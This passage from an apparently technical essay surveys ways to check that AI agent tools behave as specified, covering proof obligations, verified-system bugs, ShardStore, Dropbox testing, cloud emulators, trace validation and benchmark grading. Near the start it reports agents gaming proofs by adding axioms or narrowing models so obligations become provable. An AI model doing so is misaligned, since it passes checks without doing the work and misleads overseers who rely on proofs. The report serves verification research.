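With GPT-5, the agent worked through 27 systems in an average of 74 minutes each. The provers discharged 97.9% of all proof obligations in the final models. For the obligations that link one stage to the next, the average was 92.6%, and it fell to 82.1% for the most complex third of the systems. Without guidance on repairs, the average for that third was 46.5%. The lower figures matter more here because a simulation is not established until every step is proved. For example, if the step for `delete_file`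 is unproved, no results about deletions transfer.

A person also needs to review the repairs. Some of the agent's repair rules add an axiom, which enlarges the trusted base. An agent in the xv6 project once did something similar before the researchers caught it. An agent can also make an obligation provable by narrowing the model. One of the systems that Wang and colleagues used for comparison produced a search that could finish only if the smallest value was 3, and a model checker found no error in it.

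A gluing invariant relates one model to another, so even a complete Event-B proof does not connect the most detailed model to a running system. That connection has to be established by other means.

### Bugs at the edge of verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers. By reading code and running tests, they found 16 bugs:

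| Where | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a request to take effect more than once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal at the wrong moment made the tool accept incorrect programs |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | Verdi crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The researchers specifically searched for protocol bugs in the verified systems for more than eight months and found none, which is impressive because unverified systems have many. The bugs they did find were in components typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base.

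The 11 interface bugs are all mismatches between a contract and an implementation. Verdi's server assumed that one call to `recv`, the operating system's function for reading from a network connection, returns a whole request, but `recv` may return only part of one. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its code used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could reapply an old update, so a client could see the reply to a question but an earlier value in place of the question.

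Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these interfaces that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Their study covered only three research prototypes, and its search concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs in the rest of the trusted base. The result is still discouraging for agent tools, because most consist of a little code that calls something unverified, so nearly the whole tool is the kind of code where 11 of the 16 bugs were found.

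### ShardStore: a hash map as the specification

Amazon decided against a full proof for ShardStore, a storage program for its S3 cloud service. The program had over 40,000 lines of code, changed constantly, and already held hundreds of petabytes of customer data during a gradual rollout. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach that takes less work. For each component, developers write a *reference model*, a much simpler program with the same interface. The real index, for example, spreads its data over a disk in a complicated tree, while its reference model is an ordinary hash map in memory. The reference models total 450 lines.

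A test generates a random sequence of operations and then does this:

```
for each operation:
    run it on the real index and on the hash map
    compare the two replies
    check that both contain the same keys and values
```

The last line evaluates an abstraction function, because it computes the key-value mapping that the real data structure represents. The sequences also include background work, such as reclaiming free space or restarting. These steps do nothing in the hash map, so the test checks that they are stuttering steps. Amazon runs tens of millions of random sequences before each deployment.

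Exact equality is too strict after a failure, so the comparison depends on the kind of run. After a simulated crash, only data that ShardStore had reported as safely stored must still be readable. After a simulated disk error, a read may return nothing, but never the wrong data. Separate tools test different interleavings of concurrent operations and check for results that no sequential order could produce. Bornholt and colleagues had no effective automated way to check crashes during concurrent operations.

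The tests stopped 16 issues from reaching production. One required a combination of conditions that hardly anyone would think to test: a crash that lost the second of two disk pages, a data block just long enough to spill onto that page, and a random identifier whose last bytes happened to match the marker for a new block. The clean-up process then misread the damaged block and skipped the intact block after it, so the intact block was lost.

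Two of the 16 issues were in the reference models themselves. Finding them is reassuring because developers also use these models as mocks, which stand in for the real component in other tests. Smith's objection to simulations is weaker here because the mock and the real component run side by side, so a mistake in either can show up as a difference between them.

A reviewer found one bug that the tests should have caught. It was in the code that reads data missing from a cache, which hardly ever ran because every test used a very large cache. After someone reduced the cache size, the tests caught the bug. A single test run can refute an abstraction relation, but even a million passing runs can't show that it holds in states the test configuration doesn't reach.

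### Dropbox: testing a server from outside

Amazon's engineers can run ShardStore on a simulated disk and read its data structures. Hughes, Pierce and colleagues (2016) had no such access to Dropbox, the file synchroniser they tested in *Mysteries of Dropbox*. They installed it on several virtual machines, where they read, wrote and deleted a single file, and they treated everything else as hidden.

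The Dropbox model contains the server's copy of the file, the copy on each machine, and the set of *conflict files*, in which Dropbox saves the losing version when two machines change a file at the same time. It also records whether each machine has changes to upload and whether it has a newer version to download. Uploads and downloads are *conjectured events*, which the tester can't see. A test passes if one can insert uploads and downloads among the observed events so that the whole sequence is a run of the model. In practice, the checker tracks the possible states, as SibylFS does, and the test fails when none is left.

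This sequence, with changes on only one machine, fails:

| Observed | File on this machine | Server's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine writes "b" to a new file | "b" | Missing or "b" |
| The machine deletes the file | Missing | Missing or "b" |
| The machine reads the file and gets "b" | No possibility left | No possibility left |

The server may still have "b" after the deletion, but in the model, a machine downloads the server's copy only if another machine has changed it, and none had. With the right delay between the operations, Dropbox nevertheless restored the deleted file and left it there. An agent that deletes a file in a synchronised folder can therefore confirm with a read-back that the file is gone, and the file can still reappear a few seconds later.

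The first failures had come from errors in the model. When two machines wrote the same text at the same time, the model predicted a conflict file that never appeared. Hughes and colleagues thought Dropbox's behaviour was sensible and changed the model. They changed it again when a write took precedence over a simultaneous deletion. They then judged the reappearing file to be a bug. A mismatch shows only that the model and the service differ, so somebody has to decide which is wrong.

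In the worst case found, one machine overwrote a file just after receiving it, and Dropbox never passed on the change. A later write on another machine replaced it without creating a conflict file. Dropbox reproduced the problem and explained that it happened only when the edit fell within the same second as the incoming change and left the file size the same. The open-source synchroniser ownCloud could also lose changes, while Google Drive's behaviour matched the model.

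Testing from outside is slow, at 10 to 15 seconds per test. It is also hard to know when to stop waiting, because the synchronisers' own status icons were often wrong. The testers counted a test as failed if the machines did not all agree within 30 seconds, which is stricter than requiring that they eventually agree.

### Cloud emulators written from documentation

Trying out an agent's `terraform destroy` on real infrastructure is expensive and risky, so developers use *emulators*, local programs that imitate a cloud provider's interface. An emulator is an executable abstract model, and its mistakes carry over into whatever people test on it. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular emulator of Amazon's cloud that lets a user delete a virtual network that still contains an internet gateway, whereas the real service returns an error. Because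 the emulator lacks this precondition, a clean-up script can work locally and fail in the cloud. The emulator also covered only about a third of the operations across four Amazon services.

They propose that a language model write the emulator from the provider's documentation. The model may not write arbitrary code. It describes each kind of resource as a state machine whose operations can only read or write a variable, assert a condition, or call an operation of another resource. A public internet address, for instance, comes out roughly like this:

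```
associate(interface)
  assert    the address and the interface are in the same region
  effect    the address is attached to the interface

destroy()
  assert    the address is not attached to an interface
```

These are tool contracts, though they aren't called that. The narrow format makes it possible to check some properties automatically, such as whether an operation for viewing a resource leaves it unchanged.

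Documentation can be wrong or out of date, so the next step compares the emulator with the real cloud. A program analyses the assertions and generates call sequences for each case, including sequences that violate exactly one assertion. It then runs them on both systems. If the results differ, a language model determines whether the mistake is in the extracted description or in the documentation, and then corrects the emulator. In ShardStore the reference model defined correct behaviour, but here the real cloud does, because Amazon won't change it to match an emulator.

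The results so far are preliminary. Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026) reports that the prototype covered all the operations of Amazon's network firewall service, compared with 11% for the existing emulator. Coverage means that an operation exists in the emulator, not that it behaves correctly. Emulators that a language model wrote directly as ordinary code often failed completely on tests that update state, because they lost track of how resources depend on each other. Test cases generated from the emulator's own assertions can also miss rules that the documentation omits. The emulator has no assertion for such a rule, so the comparison will find it only if some other test happens to violate it.

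*MIRAGE* (2026) uses a language model instead of a fixed emulator to simulate a service. The model generates each reply when the request arrives, using the service's source code and recorded traffic, so the approach suits a company's own services better than those run by others. The paper contrasts this approach with *contract testing*, in which tools such as Pact check that two services agree on the fields and types of their messages, a check that a service can pass even if it deletes the wrong file.

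### Comparing logs with a specification

Tests cover only the runs that a tester sets up. *Trace validation* checks recorded runs, which may come from tests or from a system in use, against a specification, often written in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing transition systems. The program logs each important step, and a model checker searches for a run of the specification that matches the log.

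The programmer has to connect the program's variables to the specification's. In the soft-delete example, the program has a database table and the specification has the set `live`. The logging code might do this:

```
after delete_message(2) commits:
    read the ids whose deleted_at is null
    log   action = delete_message(2),   live = those ids
```

The middle line is the abstraction function, evaluated while the program runs. If the tool only moves message 2 to the trash folder, the log contains `live` = {1, 2}. The specification has no deletion step that leaves 2 in `live`, so the checker reports the mismatch. If the programmer instead logs the previous value of `live` without 2, which is quicker because it needs no query, the log always satisfies the contract, whatever is in the table. ToolGate's record had the same weakness.

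If a colleague restores a message between the commit and the query, the log records the colleague's change as an effect of the agent's call. Reading `live` inside the transaction avoids this, given a suitable isolation level.

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a check in which programmers log only some of the variables, and only when they change. The model checker searches for values of the others, much as the Dropbox test inserts uploads. This saves programmers work, but a log with fewer variables is easier to match to the specification, so a pass is weaker evidence that the program follows it. Cirstea and colleagues found discrepancies between program and specification in every program they tried.

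The method also works on industrial code. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2025) applied it to the software behind a Microsoft ledger service in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*. Together with model checking of the specification, it helped them find six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect production. The checks now run automatically whenever developers change the code. This matters because a mapping between variables goes out of date as easily as any other documentation.

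A passing log shows that one run was compatible with the specification, but not that the next run will be. If the check happens after a step, it can detect a violation but can't prevent it.

### Benchmarks that grade the final state

Agent benchmarks use abstraction functions on a large scale, though rarely under that name. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database, such as one of airline bookings. The grader then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It ignores the agent's steps and checks only the final contents and, in some tasks, whether the agent mentioned required facts.

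Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited this and other benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that an agent that does nothing succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks.

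The database comparison was accurate, but the abstraction maps a polite, correct refusal and silence to the same state, so comparing final states can't distinguish them. `clean_up`, the tool that either emptied a cache or deleted every backup, had the same problem. A grader could extend the abstract state to include what the customer was told. Running a do-nothing agent first is an easy way to find which tasks need this.

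The expected state can also be wrong. *AutoGym* (2026), which generates practice environments for agents, reduces this risk in its cloud tasks by using a program to build the emulated cloud and compute the correct answers from the same description of the resources. This makes the environment and the answers unlikely to disagree. But if the description misrepresents how a real cloud behaves, both contain the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

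### Checking a mail provider

Suppose an agent sends messages through a commercial mail provider, and its developer wants evidence that the contract of `send_email` holds. The developer cannot inspect the provider's code or servers.

Developers can prove properties of their own side of the system, such as that the runtime sends requests only to permitted addresses and uses the same idempotency key for every retry. But such a proof has to assume that the provider respects the key, and can't establish it.

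A developer can test the assumption that resending a request does not send a second message. They set up a mailbox, cut the connection just before the provider's reply arrives, send the request again and count the messages. Two copies show that the contract is false, while one copy supports it only for that kind of interruption, on that day, with that version of the provider's software. The Dropbox method also handles the hidden queue by accepting any result that some order of unseen steps could explain.

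If 1,000 independent test messages all arrive, and real messages are like the test messages, we can say with 95% confidence that the provider loses fewer than about 0.3% of messages. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, develop this idea much further for physical systems such as pendulums and robots. They use samples of a system's behaviour to build an abstract model with an interval for each transition probability, and prove that the intervals are correct with a chosen level of confidence. The proof requires independent samples from one unchanging distribution and a known limit on how sharply the next state can vary with the current one. A mail provider meets neither condition, because its software changes and one extra word in a subject line can send a message to the spam folder.

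Monitoring covers real messages: the runtime can compare its log with the provider's delivery notices and raise an alarm if a message to Ana has had no outcome after an hour. This may detect a change in the provider's behaviour since last month's tests. However, the notices come from the same provider, so if it wrongly reports a message as delivered, the log will still agree with the specification. To detect that error, the developer needs evidence from another source, such as a copy of each message sent to a mailbox at another company, or a reply from Ana.
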